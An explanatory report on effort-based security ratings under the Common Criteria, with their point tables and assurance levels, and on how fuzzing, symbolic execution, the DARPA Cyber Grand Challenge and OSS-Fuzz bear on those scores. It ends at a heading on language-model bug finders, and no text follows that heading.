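# Automated vulnerability discovery and security ratings based on attacker effort

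## What does an effort-based security rating claim?

A security rating based on attacker effort describes how hard someone would have to work to break a product. The best-known ratings of this kind come from the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory looks for ways to attack the product and scores the attacks that work. An attack scores higher the more time, skill, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. The successful attack with the lowest score sets a ceiling on the rating.

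Automated vulnerability discovery means looking for security flaws with software instead of by hand. One older technique is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes or other faults. More recently, language models with tools have begun to read code, suggest possible flaws and test them by running the program. Such tools reduce the time and skill that a successful attack requires, which are two of the five factors in the rating. An attack that was scored as three months of expert work may deserve a much lower score once a machine does part of it. Whether the ratings then need new numbers or a new basis depends largely on what they originally claimed.

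### Who takes part, and what a certificate covers

A Common Criteria evaluation has three main parties, which the Common Criteria's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) lists as developers, ITSEFs and certification bodies. The developer makes the product and provides its design documents and, for the more demanding levels, its source code. An ITSEF (information technology security evaluation facility) is a licensed laboratory whose testers are called evaluators. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

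Evaluators in every participating country work from the same manual, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 18045. It sets out the minimum an evaluator must do. National schemes have some freedom in how they supervise evaluators. For example, a certification body may ask evaluators to present their findings, or may redo the work itself. The shared minimum helps countries accept one another's certificates. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* (2026), an overview from a testing company, reports that 31 countries belong to the recognition arrangement.

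A certificate applies to a product in a stated version and configuration, which the standard calls the target of evaluation. Each target comes with a security target, a document listing the threats the product should withstand, the security functions it offers, and the assumptions about where and how people will use it. The certificate means that evaluators found no way for an attacker of a stated strength to defeat the listed functions in that version under those assumptions. As QIMA points out, this does not mean that the product is "secure". The certificate does not cover functions that the security target leaves out, and it covers an update only if the scheme reviews the product again.

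The finding also becomes less reliable over time. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, says that evaluators should search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final evaluation report.

The standard defines five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which determine how hard the evaluators look for weaknesses. (AVA stands for vulnerability assessment and VAN for vulnerability analysis.) At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses. AVA_VAN.2 adds an unstructured analysis that relies on the evaluator's experience with similar technology. At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator follows up "areas of concern" in the design documents, such as an interface so complicated that its developers probably made mistakes. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 the evaluator methodically searches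 all the design evidence, following a plan written beforehand.

Every level also includes penetration testing, in which the tester plays an attacker of a particular strength: Basic for AVA_VAN.1 and 2, Enhanced-Basic for 3, Moderate for 4 and High for 5. Buyers are more likely to see the evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which combine vulnerability analysis with requirements on design, testing and development. A table in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) shows which AVA_VAN level each EAL includes: AVA_VAN.1 for EAL1, AVA_VAN.2 for EAL2 and EAL3, AVA_VAN.3 for EAL4, AVA_VAN.4 for EAL5, and AVA_VAN.5 for EAL6 and EAL7.

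### The five factors

"Attack potential" refers to both the strength of the assumed attacker and the effort a particular attack needs. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board defines it as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the score leaves motivation out. A motivated attacker may well gather more skill and better equipment. However, motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack, and people value the same target differently. Developers can therefore consider motivation when they choose a level to aim for, while the score measures only how difficult an attack is, not how likely one is.

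Five factors make up the score.

*Elapsed time* is the total time an attacker takes to notice that a weakness may exist, work out a method and carry out the attack. The evaluator estimates it for the worst case.

*Expertise* means general skill, not knowledge of the specific product. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and protocols and the techniques for devising new attacks. Three proficient people working together still count as proficient. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of the attack require expert skill in different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

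*Knowledge of the product* depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. That information may be public, restricted (shared with partners under a non-disclosure agreement), sensitive (confined to particular teams inside the company) or critical (known to only a few individuals). If a product's design is openly published, even the design documents count as public or at most restricted.

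*Window of opportunity* measures how long the attacker needs access to the product, the risk of detection, and how many samples the attack uses up. Access is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator rules the attack out whatever its other scores. This would happen, for example, if the attack needs two weeks but the product changes a key every week.

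*Equipment* ranges from standard (a debugger, a download from the internet) through specialised to bespoke. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. The Board's examples include power-analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive. It can include very sophisticated software.

The 2022 methodology assigns these points:

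| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
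| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The points for the five factors are added together, but the factors are not independent. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board acknowledges that one can substitute for another, for example when expertise, hardware or software replaces time. In such cases, the evaluator considers the less expensive combination for the exploitation phase. The Board also mentions attack tools that other people have built and given away, which need little expertise to use. Since at least 2022, then, the methodology has included the idea that a tool can replace an attacker's time and skill. The table does not indicate how large this substitution might become.

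### From points to a level

The sum of the five factors places an attack in one of five bands:

| Sum | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product meets | AVA_VAN levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |

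High scores favour the developer because they mean that only a very capable attacker could carry out the attack. To use the table, the evaluator lists the possible attack scenarios, analyses and scores each on paper, and runs penetration tests where the analysis needs confirming. The evaluator then discards the scenarios that fail to break the product and checks the score of each successful one against the table. The product fails the evaluation if even one successful attack contradicts the level it claims. The Board gives the example of a product that aims for AVA_VAN.5 but is broken by an attack worth 21 points. It fails because it resists Moderate attackers but not High ones.

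In another of the Board's examples, a system guards access with a pass number of four to six digits, all different, and forbids runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, less 14 forbidden runs, or 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour on the sixth wrong guess, but it resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker who stops at five guesses each time can make 60 an hour without locking it. On average the attacker finds the right number after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment can do this within days. The Board arrives at a total of 1, so the product fails at every level. Scoring the "easy" access at the table's own value would make the total 2, which would not change the result.

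The case that matters most for automated discovery is ordinary software with public documentation, reachable over a network. Suppose that an expert needs three months to find a flaw in such a program and turn it into a working attack, using tools that anyone can download. The three months score 10 and the expertise 6. Public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment score nothing:

10 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 16

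Sixteen points fall in the Moderate band. If no cheaper attack succeeds, the product meets AVA_VAN.1, 2 and 3 and fails AVA_VAN.4 and 5.

All 16 points here come from elapsed time and expertise. We call the sum of those two factors the attack's *effort points*, and for software of this sort they are the entire score. An attack that requires opening up a chip in a laboratory would also get points for equipment and samples.

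The three months in the example cover both identification, working out the attack for the first time, and exploitation, carrying it out on another copy of the product. Identification should produce a script, a step-by-step description that someone else could follow, so exploitation may take far less time. The general table gives the two phases a single combined score. The separate scheme for smartcards rates each phase separately, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026).

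With the other three factors at zero, the points convert into the working time of a single expert, which gives a more concrete idea of what each level asks for:

| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score allowed for a successful attack | The same, as one expert's time on public, reachable software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | 10 | more than two weeks |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | more than two months |
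| 4 | Moderate | 20 | more than four months |
| 5 | High | 25 | more than six months |

For a program of this kind, then, the highest rating means that the evaluators know of no attack that one expert could finish in half a year. The cut-offs are not exact, because evaluators may choose an intermediate value for an attack near the edge of a range. Much of the input is also estimated, since evaluators often judge how long exploitation would take instead of carrying it out in full. They give their reasons in the evaluation report.

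### Residual vulnerabilities, and attacks nobody thought of

A product can pass evaluation with a known vulnerability. If evaluators find the 16-point attack during an evaluation at AVA_VAN.3, the product still passes, because that level assumes an Enhanced-Basic attacker and the attack requires a Moderate one. The flaw is then a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that remains in the certified product because exploiting it requires a more capable attacker than the level assumes. Products at every level may have such weaknesses. An Enhanced-Basic attacker may be able to exploit those in a product at AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and a High attacker those in a product at AVA_VAN.4. Even a product at AVA_VAN.5 may have some in the Beyond High band.

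This arrangement is reasonable as long as the effort estimate holds. Few products would pass if every conceivable weakness counted against them, and a buyer who faces only casual attackers has little reason to pay for more. But residual vulnerabilities remain unrepaired, and in the baseline example the only protection is the three months of expert work an attack would take.

The evaluation reports also may not list all such flaws. CSEC asks its evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only from the next band up, which is Enhanced-Basic in an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation because that evaluation assumes a Basic attacker. The 16-point attack is in the band above Enhanced-Basic, so an evaluator who noticed it would not need to report it.

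CSEC's reason for the rule is that vulnerabilities needing a very high attack potential will "typically not be recognized as potential vulnerabilities in the ...". Evaluators following the procedure tend to pass over attacks that clearly belong two or more bands above the assumed attacker, and they have no duty to test for them. They can only score attacks that somebody has thought of, so the rating reflects the lowest-effort successful attack that a competent team came up with in the time it had. The team may have missed one that takes less effort.

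To revise an old rating, a certification body could rescore the recorded residual vulnerabilities with new assumptions about time and skill. But the record doesn't include attacks that the evaluators dismissed as obviously too hard or never imagined, so someone would have to search the product again to find them.

The scoring has two more limits. Vulnerabilities that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination, since one can help an attacker exploit another. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board warns that the overall rating may then have to be lower than the individual scores suggest. The basic model's table also assigns no points for an attack's reliance on an unlikely chance event, although an evaluator can cite that reliance as grounds for a different rating.

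### How firm are the numbers?

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board calls both tables examples and writes that their values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments, with guidance from the certification body. It offers no derivation for the values. The methodology does not explain why a third month of work adds 3 points and a sixth only 2, or why an expert adds the same 6 points as going from one month of work to three.

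The scores can still be useful. Two laboratories that apply the same table to the same attack should get similar scores, and a buyer comparing two firewalls needs consistency more than a true unit of effort. The points work as a convention and can be changed, but nothing in the convention shows when they need changing. If work that once took an expert three months became easy, the table would still assign 10 points to three months until someone changed it, and an evaluator who still estimated three months out of habit would get the same score of 16 as before.

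ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO/IEC 18045 in May 2026. Its foreword lists the main changes as alignment with the revised ISO/IEC 15408 and reviews of the terminology and the work units, which are the smallest steps of an evaluation. The list doesn't include new point values. In September 2025, the responsible working group had described the remaining changes as editorial in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2025). The 2022 values therefore probably carried over, though a list of main changes isn't enough to confirm this.

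The annex on vulnerability assessment changed from "informative" in 2022 to "normative" in 2026, which means it is now part of the requirements rather than guidance. The practical difference may be small, since the 2022 text already instructed evaluators to use the approach unless their certification body required another.

Evaluations don't switch to a new edition immediately. In April 2026, a month before the new edition, the *CC/CEM* page of JISEC, Japan's certification scheme, still listed the 2022 version as the one for new applications.

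### Where similar scales are in use

The European Union's certification scheme, the EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria and the same methodology, as the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) explains. Certificates at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 have the assurance level "substantial", and those at AVA_VAN.3 to 5 have the level "high". Some product types have their own tables. For instance, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, treats the number of samples as a factor separate from the window of opportunity.

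The idea has also spread beyond the Common Criteria. The European standard EN 17640 describes a lighter evaluation that the laboratory carries out in a fixed amount of time, and it also includes a calculation of attack potential. Car makers use a similar table. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, offers the five factors as one way to rate the feasibility of an attack. A higher total means the attack is less feasible. ISO is also developing an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, whose intended uses include face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

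## How far did automated bug finding get before language models?

Programs were finding security flaws in other programs long before language models could read code. They mostly relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which calculates an input that will reach a chosen piece of code. Both replace work that a rating would otherwise score as an expert's time. The rating schemes have therefore already been through one round of automation, and their point tables changed little, partly because of how these tools work and where they stop finding flaws.

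### How a fuzzer searches

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, trace fuzzing to a 1990 proposal by Miller and colleagues. The simplest kind sends random data to a program and waits for a crash. Most modern fuzzers, including the widely used AFL++ and LibFuzzer, are coverage-guided, which means that they measure which parts of the code each input reaches and use that to choose what to try next. The search runs in a loop:

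1. A person writes a fuzz target, a short program that passes inputs to the code under test, and usually supplies a few sample inputs.
2. The fuzzer picks one of the stored inputs and mutates it, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which branches of the code the run went through.
4. If the run reached new code, the fuzzer adds the input to its store. Otherwise it throws the input away.
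5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug. Then it goes back to step 2.

Many memory errors do not crash a program straight away, so testers usually build the program with sanitizers. These tools insert extra checks into the code that make hidden errors visible (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*).

Coverage feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program will only process a file whose first four bytes match a certain signature. A fuzzer that guesses all four at random has one chance in about 4.3 billion on each attempt. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a correct first byte leads to a new branch, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Each byte then takes about 256 guesses on average, or roughly a thousand for all four if the fuzzer always changes the right byte. In practice it needs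 more because it also spends many attempts changing other bytes, but still far fewer than 4.3 billion.

### Calculating an input instead of guessing it

The trick fails if the program compares all four bytes in one step. Three correct bytes then produce the same result as none, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take about 50 days on average.

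Symbolic execution gets past such checks. It treats the input as an unknown, follows a path through the program and records the condition each branch imposes. A constraint solver then looks for an input that meets all of these conditions. If the faulty code runs only when 3x + 7 = 1,000,000, a fuzzer could try numbers for a long time without finding x, while the solver returns x = 333,331 almost at once.

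The drawback is the number of paths through a program. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks allow more than a billion paths, and real programs contain many thousands of checks. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, lists managing execution paths without running out of memory as one of the two main technical problems they had to solve.

Fuzzing and symbolic execution have complementary strengths. David Brumley, whose team built Mayhem, the best-known system to combine them, wrote that the fuzzer is "great at quickly finding shallow bugs, but fails on complex cases" (Defense One, 2016). The symbolic executor gets deep into a program but is not always fast enough to explore every path. In a combined system, the two share a database of interesting inputs. When the fuzzer cannot get past a check, the symbolic executor can calculate an input that passes it, and the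 fuzzer continues from there at full speed.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest to see what such systems could do without human help. The contest began with more than 100 teams, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each finalist had received $750,000 and the use of a computer with 1,000 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory, according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*.

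The final was a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams attack each other's software while defending their own. DARPA supplied the programs in compiled form, so the machines had no source code. The programs ran on DECREE, a Linux-based operating system DARPA had made for the contest, and on a network with no outside connection. Each machine had to find flaws in the programs and prove them by attacking its opponents' copies. It also had to patch its own copies automatically, as *Communications of the ACM* described. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the archive of the event, records 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, or less than six minutes a round.

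A patch can slow a program down or break one of its functions, so the machines sometimes did better by leaving a vulnerable program unpatched (Brumley, 2018).

ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?* reports a total of 650 flaws found and 420 patches built. These totals combine the results of seven machines working on the same programs, so they may count one flaw several times. The machines also found vulnerabilities that the organisers had not known about (Ionescu, 2016), and these are harder to attribute to the contest's design.

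DARPA also included some famous past flaws to see whether a machine could have caught them in time. One was the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Six of the seven machines patched it, and six produced a working proof of the vulnerability. Another was Heartbleed, which let attackers read memory from secure web servers. Six machines patched it, but only one produced a working proof. Dark Reading reports that the patches and proofs took minutes, and quotes a commentator at the event who said that people had needed days or weeks for such patches.

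In security ratings, attack potential measures the effort needed for a successful attack. The single proof on Heartbleed is better evidence of that effort than the six patches, because a machine may be able to block a flaw, for example with a general defense, without being able to exploit it.

### How Mayhem won, and what happened at DEF CON

Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, took first place and the $2 million prize. It grew out of a research system that Cha and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University. That system worked on compiled programs without debugging information and included a working exploit with every bug it reported. The exploit opened a command shell on the target, which showed that the bug was a security problem and not just a crash.

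One of the company's engineers recalls in ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* that they spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem for the contest, mostly its symbolic executor. They paired it with a fuzzer named Murphy. Mechanical Phish, which took third place, also combined symbolic execution with fuzzing, and *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) reviews this pairing in both systems. Students and researchers led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish and described it as "resilient autonomous hacking" in *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018).

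So the expertise in these systems still came from human experts, who had built it in beforehand. The machine could then apply it to any number of programs without requiring more skill. Anyone designing a rating has to decide whether those two years of engineering count towards the effort of each attack, and the smartcard rules discussed below contain an answer.

The prize included an invitation to play against people in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference held the same week, and Mayhem became the first machine to enter it (DARPA, 2016). Mike Walker, the head of the DARPA programme, had not expected the winner to do very well. Mayhem finished last, but it solved some of the challenges and was at times ahead of some of the human teams.

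The result is an imperfect comparison. The DEF CON organisers adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that Mayhem could take part, which helped the machine. But *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, by Mayhem's maker ForAllSecure, points out that the organisers had to build their own version of the contest infrastructure because DARPA kept the details of its version secret, and that the tournament used perhaps a dozen programs, all very hard. A machine that is quick on many moderate problems gains little from its speed when there are only a few difficult ones.

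### What the contest could not show

The contest showed that a machine can, at least sometimes, produce a working attack from a compiled program in minutes without human help. It is much weaker evidence of how much effort it takes to attack a product on the market.

The operating system is one reason. A program on an ordinary computer interacts with a file system, a network, other programs and dozens of libraries, and a symbolic executor needs some model of each. DARPA's purpose-built system removed most of that work. Another reason is that the programs were written for a hacking contest, so every contestant knew there were flaws to find. An evaluator looking at a firewall doesn't know that, and the developer's own testers have usually removed the easiest flaws already.

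The same ForAllSecure engineer writes that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had reported 1,200 crashes in programs from Debian, a version of Linux, after analyzing each program for only 15 minutes. For a rating based on attacker effort, the crashes show that an attacker could find a weakness quickly, but not how long it would take to turn that weakness into a working attack.

The contest also didn't publish costs. Mayhem used a thousand processor cores and a specialist team, which made it far too expensive in 2016 for the casual attacker whom the lower assurance levels assume. DARPA later ran another contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, this time with language models. Between the two contests, fuzzing, the cheaper half of Mayhem, spread much further.

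### Fuzzing as a public service

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz important open-source software for free. Shirai and colleagues describe how it runs. A project's developers upload their fuzz targets and instructions for building the software. OSS-Fuzz regularly fetches the latest code, builds it and hands it to ClusterFuzz, which spreads the fuzzing over many machines. When an input triggers a bug, the service files a report with the type of crash and the range of code changes that introduced it. The report stays private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days pass. A separate tool reports daily how much of the code the fuzzing reached.

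By default, OSS-Fuzz runs at least one session a day for each project, typically lasting around ten minutes. Traditional advice was to fuzz a single version of a program for at least 24 hours, and some practitioners recommended up to a month. OSS-Fuzz relies on repeated sessions instead, since it keeps useful inputs from one to the next.

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day for 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, of which 264 were potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the totals had grown to over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

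Shirai and colleagues studied when bugs turn up, using about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects, each with at least a year of records. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second found a bug in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around a median of 2.19%, even after thousands of sessions.

Those first sessions suggest that an attacker with a free tool has a fair chance of finding a bug in an afternoon in a product that nobody has fuzzed before, once the fuzz target exists. The bug may not be a security hole, because Shirai and colleagues count every bug equally, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The later sessions are harder to interpret because the software keeps changing. A 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues, which Shirai and colleagues cite, found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing caught.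 A good part of the steady 2% is therefore probably new bugs in new code rather than old bugs that earlier sessions missed. A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed version, so the yield for that version should fall further than these figures suggest.

### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

Many flaws may remain even when fuzzing finds few new ones. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which researchers found serious vulnerabilities after OSS-Fuzz had been running on them for years.

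In December 2024, one of GitHub's security researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities, several of them high-risk, in GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux desktops. GStreamer had been fuzzed continuously for seven years, but the fuzzer missed these bugs because the project had only two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code. Nobody had written targets for the rest. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzz targets.

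Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, looked much better tested, with 16 fuzz targets and about 60% coverage. However, the document viewer that uses Poppler also ships with a library for DjVu, an old format for scanned documents, and OSS-Fuzz did not include that library. A flaw in the DjVu library allowed an attacker to take over a computer when the user opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, new vulnerabilities kept appearing more than three years after it joined OSS-Fuzz because people had concentrated on the code that reads files and neglected the code that writes them.

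All three cases lacked human attention, and more computing power would not have replaced it. GitHub adds that some developers treat enrolment as a formality. A few projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them, although their developers assume it is.

Even with full coverage, a fuzzer can miss bugs. GitHub describes a web server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number sent by the client, so sending 4,312 makes the server divide by zero and crash. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without hitting that value, although its coverage report showed the line as tested. A solver would do better here, since 4,312 − x = 0 is a simple equation.

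Other flaws lie outside a fuzzer's working limits. Fuzzers are fast because they use small inputs and short runs, often capped at about a megabyte and a few milliseconds respectively. One flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Another, in Poppler, appears only after a counter has been incremented about 4.3 billion times, which took 12 hours in the demonstration. The long run also made an attack unrealistic, so missing a flaw outside these limits does not always harm the defender.

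An OpenSSL flaw fixed in 2024 had probably been in the code for two decades, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. Google found it by running an ordinary fuzzer with a fuzz target written by a language model, and said that the flaw "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans". Language models changed the supply of fuzz targets, which until then had depended on people with the time and knowledge to write them.

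In *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), Kilian and Ingram, who work on software security at Google, still call fuzzing vital because it produces almost no false alarms. Each report comes with an input that makes the program fail.

### Why the next bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that an attacker who doubles the number of machines running a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time may require doubling the number of machines, and the bug after that may require doubling it again.

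Their model treats fuzzing as random sampling. Each bug *i* has a probability *pᵢ* that a single random input triggers it. The chance that *n* inputs all miss the bug is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. Everything then depends on how the probabilities are spread. In real programs a few bugs are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely rare.

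Take a made-up program in which each bug is half as easy to trigger as the one before. One input in a million triggers the first bug, one in two million the second, one in four million the third, and so on. One machine tries a million inputs an hour, and the attacker has 16 hours. If we count a bug as found once the fuzzer has tried as many inputs as it needs on average, the results are:

| Machines | Bugs found in 16 hours | Time to find the first five bugs |
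|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 7 | 4 hours |
| 16 | 9 | 1 hour |
| 1,024 | 15 | 56 seconds |

A thousandfold increase in machines turns a day's work into a minute's, but it brings only ten new bugs.

Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. On a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, a single machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes on average to expose what 512 machines would expose in under a minute. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs and the same amount of newly covered code. Some programs showed even smaller gains. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

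They estimated the results for 512 machines by dividing the times recorded on single machines, which assumes that a larger fleet shares every useful input instantly and without overhead. Real fleets lose some time to coordination, so finding a new bug takes more computing power than they estimated. The rule also doesn't hold if only one bug is left or if all the remaining bugs are equally hard to trigger. In those cases, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding a bug until discovery becomes likely.

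Böhme and Falk apply the rule to a defender and an attacker. Suppose Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google fuzzes for a month on 100 times as many, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice Google's enlarged fleet would have about a 15% chance or less of finding even one new bug. That looks too low under their own rule, because a doubling is about 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and 15% of five bugs is an average of 0.75. Even so, an attacker would need several million machines for a good chance of finding one bug.

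This favours the defender and helps explain why effort ratings survived fuzzing. If an evaluator fuzzes a product thoroughly and the developer fixes the flaws found, an attacker with the same fuzzer needs a multiple of the evaluator's effort to find more. An attacker needs only one flaw, and many evaluators have far less computing power than Google, but the effort required of the attacker still rises steeply.

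The rule applies only to a given fuzzer, however. Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for their reactions, and several replied that a better tool changes how hard the bugs are to find. One pointed out that a fuzzer that knows its input grammar reaches more code with a fraction of the computing power. In the example above, a tool that triggered every bug 1,024 times as often would find the same ten extra bugs on one machine. The exponential growth in required computing power therefore protects a product only from attackers who scale up an existing method.

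### What fuzzers did to the scores

The clearest official treatment of these tools is in the rules for smartcards under the EUCC, the European certification scheme. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sorts equipment mainly by purchase price. Anything up to €10,000 is standard, from there to €200,000 it is specialised, and above that it is bespoke. Its list of typical tools puts fuzzing software and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, in the standard class. That is the cheapest class of tool, and it also contains the voltage supply and the ordinary PC. (ENISA published this version before the European Commission had adopted it, so it was not yet binding.)

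The smartcard table gives standard equipment 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, for a total of 3. If an attack uses several types of equipment, normally only the highest-rated one counts. An attacker working by hand already needs a PC, which is rated at 3 points, so using a fuzzer as well adds no equipment points. Any points the fuzzer saves on time and skill therefore reduce the total by the same amount.

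Suppose that a card's software contains a flaw in the way it handles commands. An expert might find it by hand in a little over a month. A proficient person with an off-the-shelf fuzzer might find it within a week. In both cases another proficient person can then repeat the attack from a script in less than an hour, with public information and only a few cards:

| | Expert by hand | Proficient user with a fuzzer |
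|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: equipment | 1 | 1 |
| Exploitation: time | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The fuzzer lowers the attack's score by 6 points, 3 for time and 3 for expertise. The card would have failed either way, because on the smartcard scale any successful attack worth 15 points or less leaves the product with no rating. An easily exploited software flaw scores so few points in the table that there is little left for automation to remove.

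Security ratings for ordinary software could fall further. On the general Common Criteria table, the three months of expert work from the earlier example score 16 points, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3. If a proficient person with a fuzzer could find and exploit the same flaw within a week, the score would be 4 points (1 for time and 3 for expertise), which is a failing score at every level.

Buying machines has a smaller effect on the rating than buying skill. By Böhme and Falk's rule, three months of pure fuzzing on one machine would take a little over four hours on 512 machines. That removes the 10 points for time, but hundreds of linked PCs count as specialised equipment, which adds 4, so the rating drops by 6 points. The reduction applies only to the time spent waiting for a machine, because someone still has to write the fuzz target and turn the crash into an attack.

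Fuzzing did not make security certificates worthless, probably because evaluators can use fuzzers too. A flaw that a standard fuzzer finds in a week should come up during the evaluation, and the developer then has to fix it or give up the claimed level. The remaining attacks mostly exploit flaws that the fuzzer missed, and those still take an expert's time. If so, fuzzing removed the easy flaws from certified products and barely changed the scores of the hard ones. This depends on evaluators fuzzing the product well. GStreamer had been fuzzed for seven years, but only through two narrow fuzz targets, and one researcher still found 29 vulnerabilities.

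ENISA's rules also count the time and expertise spent developing a new type of attack towards the score, but only until a date that the certification bodies set. After that, the attack is part of the state of the art and its development earns the product no more points. Under such a rule, the two years of work on Mayhem would eventually stop adding to the score. Complex software that an attacker writes specially can count as bespoke equipment or as time and expertise, but not as both. ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables as computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to get.

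The definitions of skill are harder to update in this way. ENISA counts a person as proficient if they can operate off-the-shelf tools with the help of the manual. An expert can devise new attacks that such tools cannot handle, or adapt a complex attack to a new target. Fuzzers fit this division well because a person still has to choose what to test and interpret the crashes. If a cheap tool could adapt attacks itself, it would give a proficient user the abilities ENISA expects of an expert, but the present rules would still class it as standard equipment because of its low price.

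## What can language-model bug finders do now, and at what cost?

In 2025 and 2026, language models took over much of the work that fuzzers had left to people, and the strongest models could also turn a flaw into a working attack. The drop in a security rating depends on how much time and skill such an attack still takes, and on the cost of the search, which determines which attackers can afford it.

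### How a language-model bug finder works

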